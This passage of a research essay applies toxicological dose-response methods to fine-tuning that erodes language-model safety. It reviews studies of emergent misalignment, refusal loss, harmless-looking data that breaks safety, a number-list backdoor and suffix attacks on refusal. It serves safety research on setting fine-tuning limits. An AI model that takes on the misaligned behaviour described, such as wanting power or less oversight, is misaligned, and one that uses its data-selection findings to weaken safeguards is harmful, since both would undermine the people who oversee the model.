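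A narrow test can miss harm. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, the same formula as EFSA's extra risk. After training on insecure code, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use, but discriminatory behaviour rose by 18% on this scale. Judged by those questions alone, the whole run would count as a NOAEL, even though the rise in discrimination exceeded a benchmark response of 10%.

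Test results also depend on the instructions the model is given. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the early-stopped versions of two models with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). But under three provocative instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, almost as often as the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and far more often than the secure-code version (21% to 27%). Stopping early apparently hid much of Qwen3-235B's misalignment without preventing it, much as diluting the training data did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

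### Bad medical advice

The result for insecure code did not hold for reckless medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on such advice, and all became misaligned. Eleven had a last safe step between 1 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had none. On average, the 11 models had made 38.6% of their progress by that step, and none had reached 90%. The 38.6% and the earlier 93% for code aren't strictly comparable, because they measured progress here by the fall in training loss but tested the skill itself for code. Even so, the last safe steps came far earlier than any in the code experiment.

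One likely reason is that the test and the training data overlap. A model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice will probably do badly on unfinished sentences about human safety. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that test prompts produced more misalignment the closer they were to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

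Some of the early harm may therefore be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread to unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues separate the two by removing test questions on the same subject as the training data. This helps in studying emergent misalignment, but a provider setting a limit should count both kinds of harm, since dangerous medical advice harms people whether or not the model also misbehaves on other subjects.

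Truthfulness lasted longer. It declined in seven of the 12 medical models. Six of those seven had a safe checkpoint, and by that checkpoint they had made an average of 88.1% of their progress. Early stopping could therefore produce a model that gives bad medical advice on request, perhaps for testing students, but remains truthful on other subjects, though not one that also passes the alignment test.

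### A lower learning rate for GPT-4o

Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training partway through an epoch because OpenAI's service doesn't provide mid-epoch checkpoints. Instead, they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a reduction of 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

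Under Haber's rule, training at 0.03 times the learning rate should have the same effect as stopping after the first 3% of a normal run, which is little more than one step of a 43-step run. A single step seems unlikely to teach GPT-4o nearly the whole task and cause a quarter of the misalignment, so Haber's rule probably fails here too. If the gap had been proportional to the learning rate, it would have shrunk to about 0.07 points.

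This was one run at one reduced rate, so it gives two points on a curve. Other evidence suggests that changing the learning rate may not separate the task from the harm as well in other cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same training loss. They didn't test a cut as large as the one for GPT-4o, and financial advice may be more like medical advice than code, in that the model learns the task and the harm together.

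### Does misalignment arrive suddenly?

A safe step would be a more natural limit if models changed abruptly. Some researchers have reported such abrupt changes, or phase transitions, in emergent misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and declined last, after style and persona had changed. That agrees with the finding that models learn to write insecure code before they become misaligned.

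Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for a transition inside the model. An earlier study by Turner and colleagues had reported that the LoRA weights turned sharply in a new direction at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At each step they compared the weights with those five steps earlier and five steps later. If v is the vector of weights and t the step, they calculated

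cosine of the angle between (vₜ₋₅ − vₜ) and (vₜ₊₅ − vₜ).

The value is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have reversed direction. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and the later phases had no comparable spike. The model did become misaligned, so these findings cast doubt only on the internal signal.

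They also found that a difference in answer length had distorted one of their results. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, most of this apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Length differences could distort any comparison of two training sets, including secure and insecure code.

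A scoring cutoff can make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and that the average falls from 80 to 70, 60 and then 50. The share of answers below 30 would be 0.04%, 0.4%, 2.3% and 9.1%. A plot of that share alone would look almost flat at first and then rise steeply.

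Schreiber and Goldstein mostly avoid this problem by comparing average scores. Even so, alignment in one DeepSeek-V3.1 run stayed nearly level until step 8 and then fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues saw a more gradual pattern in most of their models, with misalignment rising logarithmically as the training loss fell. The evidence doesn't support a single point of sudden change that a provider could find once and use for every model, and it is unclear whether any true threshold exists.

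Rao and colleagues go further and describe emergent misalignment as brittle. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that new datasets produce the effect more consistently and that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than misbehaving only on the training task. Both could be right, since an effect can be easy to produce and still depend heavily on the details of the data.

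### Testing for a trend

Instead of asking at each dose whether there is significant harm, researchers can ask whether harm rises with the dose across the whole experiment. The Cochran–Armitage trend test does this for yes-or-no outcomes:

Z = Σ (dᵢ − d̄) xᵢ / √( p(1 − p) × Σ nᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)² )

Here xᵢ of the nᵢ answers at dose dᵢ are harmful, p is the harmful share of all answers, and d̄ is the average dose, weighted by the number of answers. If there is no trend, Z will be between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

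Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, used this test on models trained to follow different sets of written principles. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained to be helpful and harmless, and gave it 0, 500 or 1,000 more training samples based on the same principles. They asked it about 779 statements, including ones about wanting more power or less human oversight, and counted the answers that would be dangerous coming from a very capable AI.

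| Added samples | Risky answers | Compared with the previous dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.8% | |
| 500 | 49.2% | p = 0.205 |
| 1,000 | 51.1% | p = 0.478 |

Neither increase is significant by itself, so comparing each dose with the one before would not detect any harm. The trend test gives Z = 2.08 and p = 0.038, but the evidence is modest because a second way of judging the same answers gave p = 0.080.

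With only three doses, the trend test is hardly better than comparing the highest dose with the control. The doses are equally spaced and the groups are the same size, so the middle dose equals the average dose and its term in the test's numerator is zero. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the difference between 0 and 1,000 samples, and comparing those two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.04.

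The trend test helps more with a longer series. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises in a straight line from 5% to 10% over eight doses, with 240 answers at each. Comparing only the first and last doses would have about a 55% chance of detecting the rise, while the trend test would have about a 78% chance.

The trend test can miss harm that peaks and then falls. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained the Mistral model on principles drawn from Aristotle's account of virtue, and tested it on 240 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 3.8% of them with no added samples, 9.6% with 500 and 6.2% with 1,000. The first increase was significant (p = 0.017), but the trend was not (p = 0.268). Experimenters who expect a peak, which several teams have found in ordinary fine-tuning, should also compare each dose with the control.

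The equivalent for Schreiber and Goldstein's average scores would be to fit a line to the gap between the secure-code and insecure-code models across all checkpoints. Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so the experimenters would need to repeat the training with perhaps ten seeds and test whether the average slope was above zero.

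## Whether any amount of fine-tuning is safe

A NOAEL of 20 training steps could mean that 20 steps do no harm, or only that they do too little harm for the test to detect. Toxicologists have long argued over which is more likely at low doses. For fine-tuning, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to suspect undetected harm. It argues that, under certain conditions, safety loss begins early in training and grows with the fourth power of training time.

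### Directions and curvature

A model with a billion weights corresponds to a point in a space with a billion dimensions, and fine-tuning moves that point. A direction in this space specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others, such as one rising by two units for every unit that another falls. Moving the point in some directions strongly affects whether the model refuses harmful requests, but moving it in most directions has little effect.

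Springer and colleagues define safety loss as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to safe answers. They assume that safety training left the model at the best possible point by this measure, like the bottom of a valley. Moving a short distance s from the bottom then costs about

safety loss = ½ × λ × s²

where λ is the curvature in that direction. It is large where the valley is steep and close to zero where the valley is flat.

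Fine-tuning on ordinary data often weakens refusal, so the updates can't be moving the weights in random directions. Random updates would be reassuring, because in a model with 8 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, a random step would put only about one part in 80 million of its squared length into the sensitive ones.

### Three conditions and a fourth power

Springer and colleagues' explanation requires three conditions:

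- Safety depends on a small number of directions with high curvature.
- The first gradient of the fine-tuning run is almost at right angles to those directions, so the first steps look harmless.
- As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions.

An invented model with only two weights, x and y, shows how a fourth power follows. Both weights start at zero. Safety depends only on y, at a cost of ½λy², and fine-tuning minimises −x − cxy, where c is a constant. At first the gradient moves only x, so after a training time t (learning rate times steps) x is about t. The push on y is c times x, so it grows as x grows. Like an accelerating car, y covers a distance of about ½ct². Putting this distance into the cost formula gives

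safety loss ≈ ½λ × (½ct²)² = λc²t⁴ / 8.

If the training data push on y from the start, the distance grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t². Openly harmful data probably have this effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that updates from just ten harmful examples directly altered the directions a small Llama model used for refusal.

### Gaps in the argument

The fourth-power law is a lower bound, so when its conditions hold, the loss is at least a constant times t⁴ during some early stretch of training and could be much larger. The bound is weakest at the very start of the run, the part that matters most for a threshold. If the first gradient overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, the proof has to subtract a term proportional to t from the t² term in its bound on the distance moved. For short enough times, the subtracted term is the larger of the two.

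The printed proof also leaves an error in the loss that may be as large as a constant times t³. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the bound may fall below zero and guarantee nothing. In the two-weight example, the error is zero because safety doesn't depend on x. For a real model, someone would have to show that the error is small.

Another gap is that the theorem describes plain gradient descent with very small steps, but most runs use AdamW. Suppose the sensitive direction is (1, −10) and the gradient is (10, 1), which are at right angles because 10 × 1 + 1 × (−10) = 0. AdamW's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, so it moves along (1, 1), which isn't at right angles to (1, −10). A run can therefore meet the second condition and still take a first step that has a component along the sensitive direction.

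Four of the original team, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), make more cautious claims in a June abstract. It appears to describe a revised version of the paper, although the index that carries it lists it under the title of a different paper, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. The February version described the loss of safety as "structurally inevitable" under the three conditions. In the June abstract, Turbal and colleagues describe the conditions as sufficient for degradation and write that protection based only on the first gradient "can fail".

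### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They estimated the curvature from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score by putting the final change in the weights into the curvature formula. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the ordinary ones. It missed a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for the damage they cause, and it didn't work clearly for LoRA. Because the score requires the finished weights, a developer can use it as a warning before a safety test but not before training.

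The researchers didn't measure how fast the gradient turns, because they thought it would take too much computation. They also didn't plot safety loss against training time, so the predicted fourth-power relationship between the two is untested. Not all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, although the researchers write that it did. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics. The same mathematics examples raised Qwen's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

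Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also found that safety depends on relatively few directions, which supports part of the theory. But additional safety training reduced the curvature in those directions roughly a hundredfold, whereas Springer and colleagues describe safety as occupying sharply curved directions. Part of this drop may come from the method, since gradients on refusal examples shrink as a model learns to refuse. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the curvature in part of the last layer rose 11-fold. Springer and colleagues allow the geometry to change during training, but only if the change is weak compared with how much the gradient turns.

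Guo and colleagues' main results also start too late to show a fourth-power relationship, because almost the whole rise in harmful responses had happened by the first measurement. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, or 25 steps, raised the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. Using 5,000 examples gave a rate of 71.2%.

### How a steep curve imitates a threshold

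As an illustration, suppose the harmful-response rate follows the law exactly and has risen by 16 percentage points after 40 steps. Halving the number of steps divides the rise by 2⁴, or 16. The last column shows how many answers a tester would need from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, assuming the original model's rate is 1%.

| Steps | Rise in harmful-response rate | Answers needed from each model |
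|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 points | About 50 |
| 20 | 1 point | About 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.06 points | About 410,000 |

A test with 500 requests would easily detect the harm at 40 steps, but would miss it at 20 steps about three times in four. After a miss, the tester would report a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 20 steps and might mistake it for a threshold, although the law has none. Springer and colleagues offer this as an explanation for safety failures that seem sudden, such as the reported phase transitions in emergent misalignment. The law must also break down by 80 steps, where it would give an impossible rise of 256 points.

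### Spare capacity

Toxicologists who expect a threshold usually cite spare capacity or repair as the reason. An organ with spare capacity can lose some cells and still function. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the margin by which refusal beats compliance, which Guo and colleagues measured as the score of the most likely refusal word minus that of the most likely compliant word at the start of an answer. If the margin for a request is 5 and fine-tuning lowers it to 4, a model that always picks the higher-scoring word will still refuse.

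Each request may therefore have its own threshold, but a set of requests need not have one. If the margins follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, about 0.1% of requests have a negative margin and get a harmful answer. Lowering every margin by 1 raises the share to 2.3%, and lowering it by 2 raises it to 16%. Most deployed models also choose words partly at random. If the choice were between two words, lowering the margin from 5 to 4 would raise the chance of compliance from 0.7% to 1.8%, so even a single request would have no threshold.

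Research on the "safety basin" is weak evidence for a threshold below which fine-tuning is safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises experiments in which random changes to the weights left safety intact up to a boundary, where it collapsed abruptly. But random changes mostly miss the directions to which safety is sensitive, so they would do little harm at first even without a threshold. *AsFT* (2025) also defines the basin as every change, along two random directions, that keeps the harmful-response rate below a chosen cutoff, so the rate could rise steadily inside the basin without being counted as a loss of safety.

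### Whether anything repairs a model

Ordinary fine-tuning includes nothing designed to restore refusal, and the "elasticity" effect works against restoring it. Weight decay, a common setting, does act a little like repair with LoRA, because it shrinks the trained weights slightly at every step and so pulls the model back towards the original. At a learning rate of 0.0002 and a typical decay setting of 0.01, it removes about four millionths of the LoRA change per step. Undoing half the change would take roughly 170,000 steps, far more than most runs use.

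A developer could add a stronger pull towards the original weights, but this wouldn't necessarily create a threshold. If training pushes the weights with force a, and the pull back is r times the distance moved, the weights settle at a distance of a/r, so even a small push leaves some change. Repair produces a threshold only if it can completely cancel small amounts of damage.

Repair from outside works much better. Guo and colleagues brought the harmful-response rate down to 0% after the 100-example runs by training on ten safety examples, and 50 were enough after runs on 5,000 examples. Starting each answer with a fixed apology reduced one model's rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests largely intact but disrupts the link to refusal. When they copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into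 the fine-tuned one at the start of an answer, 97% of the lost margin returned. A provider could therefore add brief safety training after every customer's run, but would need to check that the model hadn't begun refusing harmless requests. This repair doesn't make the customer's dose harmless, and anyone who controls the weights can skip it.

### Straight lines and background harm

Regulators often use a linear no-threshold model for radiation and for chemicals that damage DNA, because a single damaged cell may be enough to cause cancer. In this model, doubling a small dose doubles the added risk. Assessors draw a straight line from the doses they can study down to zero and use its slope to find the dose that would add, say, one cancer per million people. Fine-tuning would fit this model if each example weakened refusal by a fixed amount, regardless of the examples before it.

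The choice of dose–response model matters a great deal at low doses. If 40 steps add 16 points, a straight line gives 0.4 points per step, so a limit of 0.1 points would allow a quarter of a step, which is effectively a ban on fine-tuning. Under the fourth-power law, the same limit would allow 11 steps.

Toxicologists have another argument for linearity that doesn't depend on single damaged cells. If a chemical adds to a process that already causes disease in unexposed people, the first dose doesn't start at the flat bottom of the curve. It starts partway up, where the curve already has a slope. Suppose that a model has already had the equivalent of b harmful steps and receives d more. Under the fourth-power law, the added harm is proportional to

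(b + d)⁴ − b⁴ ≈ 4b³d

when d is small compared with b. The right-hand side is a straight line in d. With the numbers in the table, one step on a fresh model adds about 0.000006 points, but one step after 20 earlier ones adds 0.2 points. A second run of 20 steps in the same direction adds 15 points, although the first added only 1. A customer who fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model can't assume that its earlier NOAEL still applies.

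Models also give some harmful answers before any fine-tuning, and the original Llama's rate of this background harm was 6.2%. Guo and colleagues' two more heavily aligned versions of Llama gave no harmful answers to the 330 test requests, but the true rate could still be almost 1%. Background harm implies a linear dose–response only if fine-tuning adds to the process that causes it. If the original model complies because it misunderstands some requests, while fine-tuning narrows its refusal margins, the two kinds of harm may occur independently.

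The same point shows why Springer and colleagues' assumption that the model starts at a perfect optimum for safety matters. At the optimum, a small move in any direction barely changes safety, but if the model starts away from it, safety changes in proportion to the distance moved, and the early part of the curve is a straight line.

### When a low dose helps

The dose–response line can also slope downward. Some toxicologists argue that low doses of certain harmful substances are beneficial, an effect called hormesis. They usually explain it as a defensive response that more than compensates for the damage.

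Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs on Alpaca show a similar pattern:

| Model | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The models kept almost all their general ability after 100 examples, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the fall. Chance might explain it, especially for Qwen, since each figure after fine-tuning is an average of only two runs. Models have no known defensive response that would overcompensate. A simpler explanation is that the original models weren't as safe as they could be, and a small change happened to make them safer. Guo and colleagues' more heavily aligned Llama models started at 0%, so they had no room to improve, and the same 100 examples raised their rates to 24.5% and 11.0%. A provider therefore shouldn't count on a benefit that depends on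 the model's starting point and may reverse at a higher dose.

### Upper and lower bounds from other theories

A lower bound on harm can warn that a dose is dangerous, but only an upper bound can show that it is safe. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* provides an upper bound for training that keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original ones:

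safety gap after ≤ safety gap before + L × ε.

The safety gap measures how far the model's answers are from ideal safe ones, and L is the greatest rate at which the gap can change within that distance. For a fixed L, the bound rises linearly with distance, but the actual loss can follow any curve beneath it, including a fourth power or a threshold. To turn the bound into a limit, a developer would need a reliable value of L, which is hard to find for a large model. The experiments accompanying the theorem also provide little evidence about refusal, because they used Orca, a set of general instructions, as the safety data.

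*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a safety guarantee from a model's tolerance of random noise. Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when the experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to its weights. Under the standard bound, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved a Euclidean distance of about 0.004. In full fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002, the first step moves each of the model's 7.6 billion weights by about 0.00002, for a Euclidean distance of about 1.7. That single step would reduce the guaranteed score to practically zero, though the model might remain safe for much longer.

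Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, prove a lower bound that adds up the damage step by step:

increase in safety loss ≥ Σ ηₖIₖ − (β/2) Σ ηₖ²|gₖ|².

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at step k, gₖ is the gradient, and β is an upper bound on the curvature of the safety loss. Iₖ measures how strongly the step works against safety, and is negative if the step improves it. The second sum accounts for curvature and becomes negligible when the learning rate is very small.

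Under this theorem, the shape of the curve depends on how Iₖ changes during a run, so experimenters need to measure that change. If every step works against safety equally, the loss grows linearly. In the two-weight example, Iₖ starts at zero and grows with t³, so its sum again grows with t⁴.

### Telling the curves apart

The table compares three curves that all give a rise of 16 points at 40 steps, again as an illustration.

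| Steps | Straight line | Fourth power | Threshold at 10 steps, then a cubic rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

A moderately large test at 20 steps could rule out the straight line. Telling the other two apart is much harder, because they never differ by more than about 0.4 points. Even if experimenters could do so, they would still have to rule out a threshold at five steps, or at two. A test of harmful answers cannot rule out a threshold below the lowest dose at which it can detect harm.

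Experimenters could learn more by taking a fixed set of harmful requests with standard refusals and calculating the log-probability of each refusal after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. This involves no random sampling of answers, so very small changes are visible. Doubling the number of steps should double the drop in log-probability if the relationship is linear, quadruple it under a square law and multiply it by 16 under a fourth-power law. Plain gradient descent with a small, constant learning rate would test the theorem, and repeating the runs with AdamW would show what customers would get. Almost any change in the weights alters these probabilities slightly, so a true threshold is unlikely on this measure. The harmful-response rate could still have a practical threshold if every refusal margin were wide enough.

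Whether any amount of fine-tuning is safe matters most to a developer who wants to promise that a particular dose does no harm. Under the fourth-power law, ten steps of fine-tuning raise the rate of harmful answers by only 0.06 percentage points, but that would mean about 600 more harmful answers for every million harmful requests.

A limit based on a benchmark dose avoids most of the dispute because it relies on the range where harm is measurable. For a rise of 5 points, the benchmark dose is 29.9 steps on the fourth-power curve and 30.4 on the threshold curve, whereas for a rise of 0.01 points, the doses are 6 and 13 steps. A provider can therefore set a limit from the 5-point dose and a safety margin without knowing whether a threshold exists.

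## Why equal doses have unequal effects

The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor measure of dose because some examples do more harm than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on sets of 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Random sets led to an average harmful-response rate of 13.0% over five runs. A set chosen for its resemblance to harmful training data led to a rate of 71.0%, slightly higher than the 65.8% from 100 openly harmful examples. The chosen examples looked harmless, and many were lists or maths questions.

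Toxicologists would call this a difference in potency. They define relative potency as the ratio of the doses that cause the same effect, so the chosen examples aren't necessarily 71/13, or 5.5, times as potent as the random ones. If both kinds of data followed a log-logistic curve with the same slope b, the relative potency of the chosen set would be 16 raised to the power 1/b, because its odds of a harmful answer are about 16 times as high. That is 16 if b is 1, 4 if b is 2, and more than 250 if b is 0.5. Measuring b would take experiments with several sizes of each set.

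### Scoring individual examples

The set that gave 71.0% came from comparing the model's internal representations of the examples. He and colleagues' second method compared gradients. If training takes one small step on example z at learning rate η, the loss on another example z′ falls by about

η × g(z) · g(z′),

where g is the gradient for each example. The product is large when the two gradients point the same way, so an ordinary example whose gradient resembles that of a harmful example makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues scored each example by its similarity to harmful answers minus its similarity to refusals. The 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave a harmful-response rate of 66.5%, and the 100 lowest-scoring gave 3.8%. When they left out the comparison with refusals, the lowest-scoring set did more harm than the highest-scoring one.

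Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, greatly reduced the computation needed for this kind of comparison by compressing the gradients and computing them only for the last four blocks of layers. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, in about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% that most resembled unsafe answers, trained three small models on the rest, and tested them with an automated attack that adds a specially tuned string to each harmful request. The attack's success rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 30.3% for Llama and from 48.3% to 41.3% for Olmo. Removing a random 20% gave no clear benefit.

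Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the score could tell insecure code from secure code, using models that had already become misaligned. It ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. They use the score only to rank examples and don't claim that an example with twice the score does twice the harm.

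Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, measure the model's internal activity instead of its gradients. They give the model 100 harmful requests, each paired once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. Subtracting the average activity for the refusals from the average for the harmful answers gives a compliance direction, v. The score of a training example is

(h(answer in the training file) − h(model's own answer)) · v,

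where h is the average activity over an answer. A high score means that training would move the model from its usual way of answering towards compliance.

The team trained three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from each of two ordinary datasets. The table gives harmful-response rates on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model and data | Before | 1,000 random | Highest-scoring 1,000 | Lowest-scoring 1,000 |
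|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

In five of the six cases, fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring examples made the model safer. Llama Guard, an ordinary content filter, did much worse at finding safe data. When the team used it to rank the Dolly examples for Llama 3, the 1,000 it rated most harmful gave a rate of 82.5%, but the 1,000 it rated least harmful still gave 66.8%, well above the 37.0% for random examples.

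A score that separates examples at the extremes may still rank those in the middle badly. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tests this with five groups of 1,000 examples, taken at intervals from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Its score measures how far one example would push the weights towards a model trained on harmful data and away from one trained to be safe. For Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, the five groups gave rates of 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.5%.

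The rates fell steadily in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful direction. This somewhat overstates the method's success, because the researchers sometimes changed the checkpoint used for scoring when their first choice predicted poorly. They list a lower-ranked checkpoint for three of the 12 combinations.

The order of the groups carried over between models, but the amount of harm didn't. When the researchers ranked Dolly using Qwen's scores and trained Llama 3.1 on the groups, the rate fell from 79.6% for the most harmful group to 28.0% for the safest. With Llama's own scores, the safest group produced a rate of only 4.7%. Potency also depended on the training settings. At a fifth of the usual learning rate, Qwen's most harmful group produced a rate of only 13.9%.

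### Adding potencies across a training file

Toxicologists use relative potency to assess mixtures of chemicals such as dioxins, pollutants that act on the body in much the same way but differ greatly in strength. Assessors choose one well-studied dioxin as the reference and give each of the others a relative potency factor, which is the reference's dose for a given effect divided by the other chemical's dose for the same effect. They then multiply each amount by its factor and add the results, a method called dose addition. For example, two units of the reference plus ten units of a chemical with a factor of 0.1 count as three units of the reference.

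The equivalent for a training file is

effective dose = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

where rᵢ is the potency of example i relative to a typical ordinary example. As an illustration, suppose that a file has 950 ordinary examples with a potency of 1 and 50 with a potency of 16. Its effective dose is 950 + 800 = 1,750 ordinary examples, so 5% of the file supplies 46% of the dose. A provider could read the expected harm from the dose–response curve for ordinary data at 1,750 examples.

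The sum also needs to reflect the training settings. In plain gradient descent, an example's influence is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. This may explain why He and colleagues found that training on the whole of Alpaca gave a rate of 34.6%, about half the rate for 100 of its examples. The 100 examples had five passes with a batch size of 20, while the whole dataset had one pass with a batch size of 128. If the learning rates were equal, each example had 32 times as much influence in the smaller run.

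Dose addition can fail because the gradient formula holds only for a small step, and an example's effect can change as the weights move. A score calculated at the start could therefore miss data that become damaging later, as the theory behind the fourth-power law would predict. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports better results from scoring examples at checkpoints where safety was already sensitive to small changes. With less sensitive checkpoints, the rate for the highest-scoring group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, and the groups were no longer in the right order.

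Some examples also act as antidotes. Reddy and colleagues removed different shares of Tulu 3 before training a small Llama model:

| Share removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 39.0% |

Removing more examples made the model less safe, which could not have happened if all of them had been harmful. The filter had probably begun to remove examples that protect the model. Even at 20%, it removed about 40% of the examples in two collections designed for safety training, including some plain refusals. The sum can give protective examples a negative potency, but a score that ranks refusals among the most harmful examples can't provide the correct value.

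Examples can also interact. Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers had no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with contrasting lists, so adding up their separate potencies could not have predicted the result. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues found that similar examples may reinforce each other (*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, 2026). They grouped the examples in Alpaca by the model's internal representations and drew 100 at random from a single group of list-style questions. These did more damage than the 100 examples that He and colleagues' method ranked as most harmful.

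Dose addition also assumes that all the components act in the same way. For chemicals that act independently, toxicologists combine the probabilities of harm instead:

combined probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Two independent risks of 10% give a combined risk of 19%. This way of combining risks might suit a file in which some examples weaken refusal and others cause emergent misalignment. Experimenters could test both methods by mixing high-scoring and low-scoring examples in known amounts and comparing the measured harm with each prediction.

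### The same data in different models

How much an example erodes safety depends partly on how the model would have answered anyway. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on them. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers. With its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer after one epoch than before fine-tuning, but slightly less safe by the end of training. The training procedure alone therefore causes little of the damage. This fits the DataShield score, which is close to zero when the training answer matches the model's own.

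Models that answer differently should be affected differently by the same fine-tuning file. In the DataShield experiments, fine-tuning on 10,000 random Alpaca examples produced a harmful-response rate of 23.8% in Llama 3 8B, but 61.8% in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two Llama models are the same size and come from the same company, so a provider can't assume that a limit set for one version will work for the next.

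Hsiung and colleagues tested whether a model's original safety training data also matter. Developers rarely publish these data, so the team started with a version of Llama-2-7B without safety training and added safety examples themselves. They chose the examples most or least similar to the later fine-tuning data, then trained the model on Alpaca.

| Safety examples | Harmfulness before Alpaca | Harmfulness after Alpaca |
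|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 55.3% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% | 44.7% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% | 39.7% |
| All 7,700 or so | 3.3% | 32.3% |

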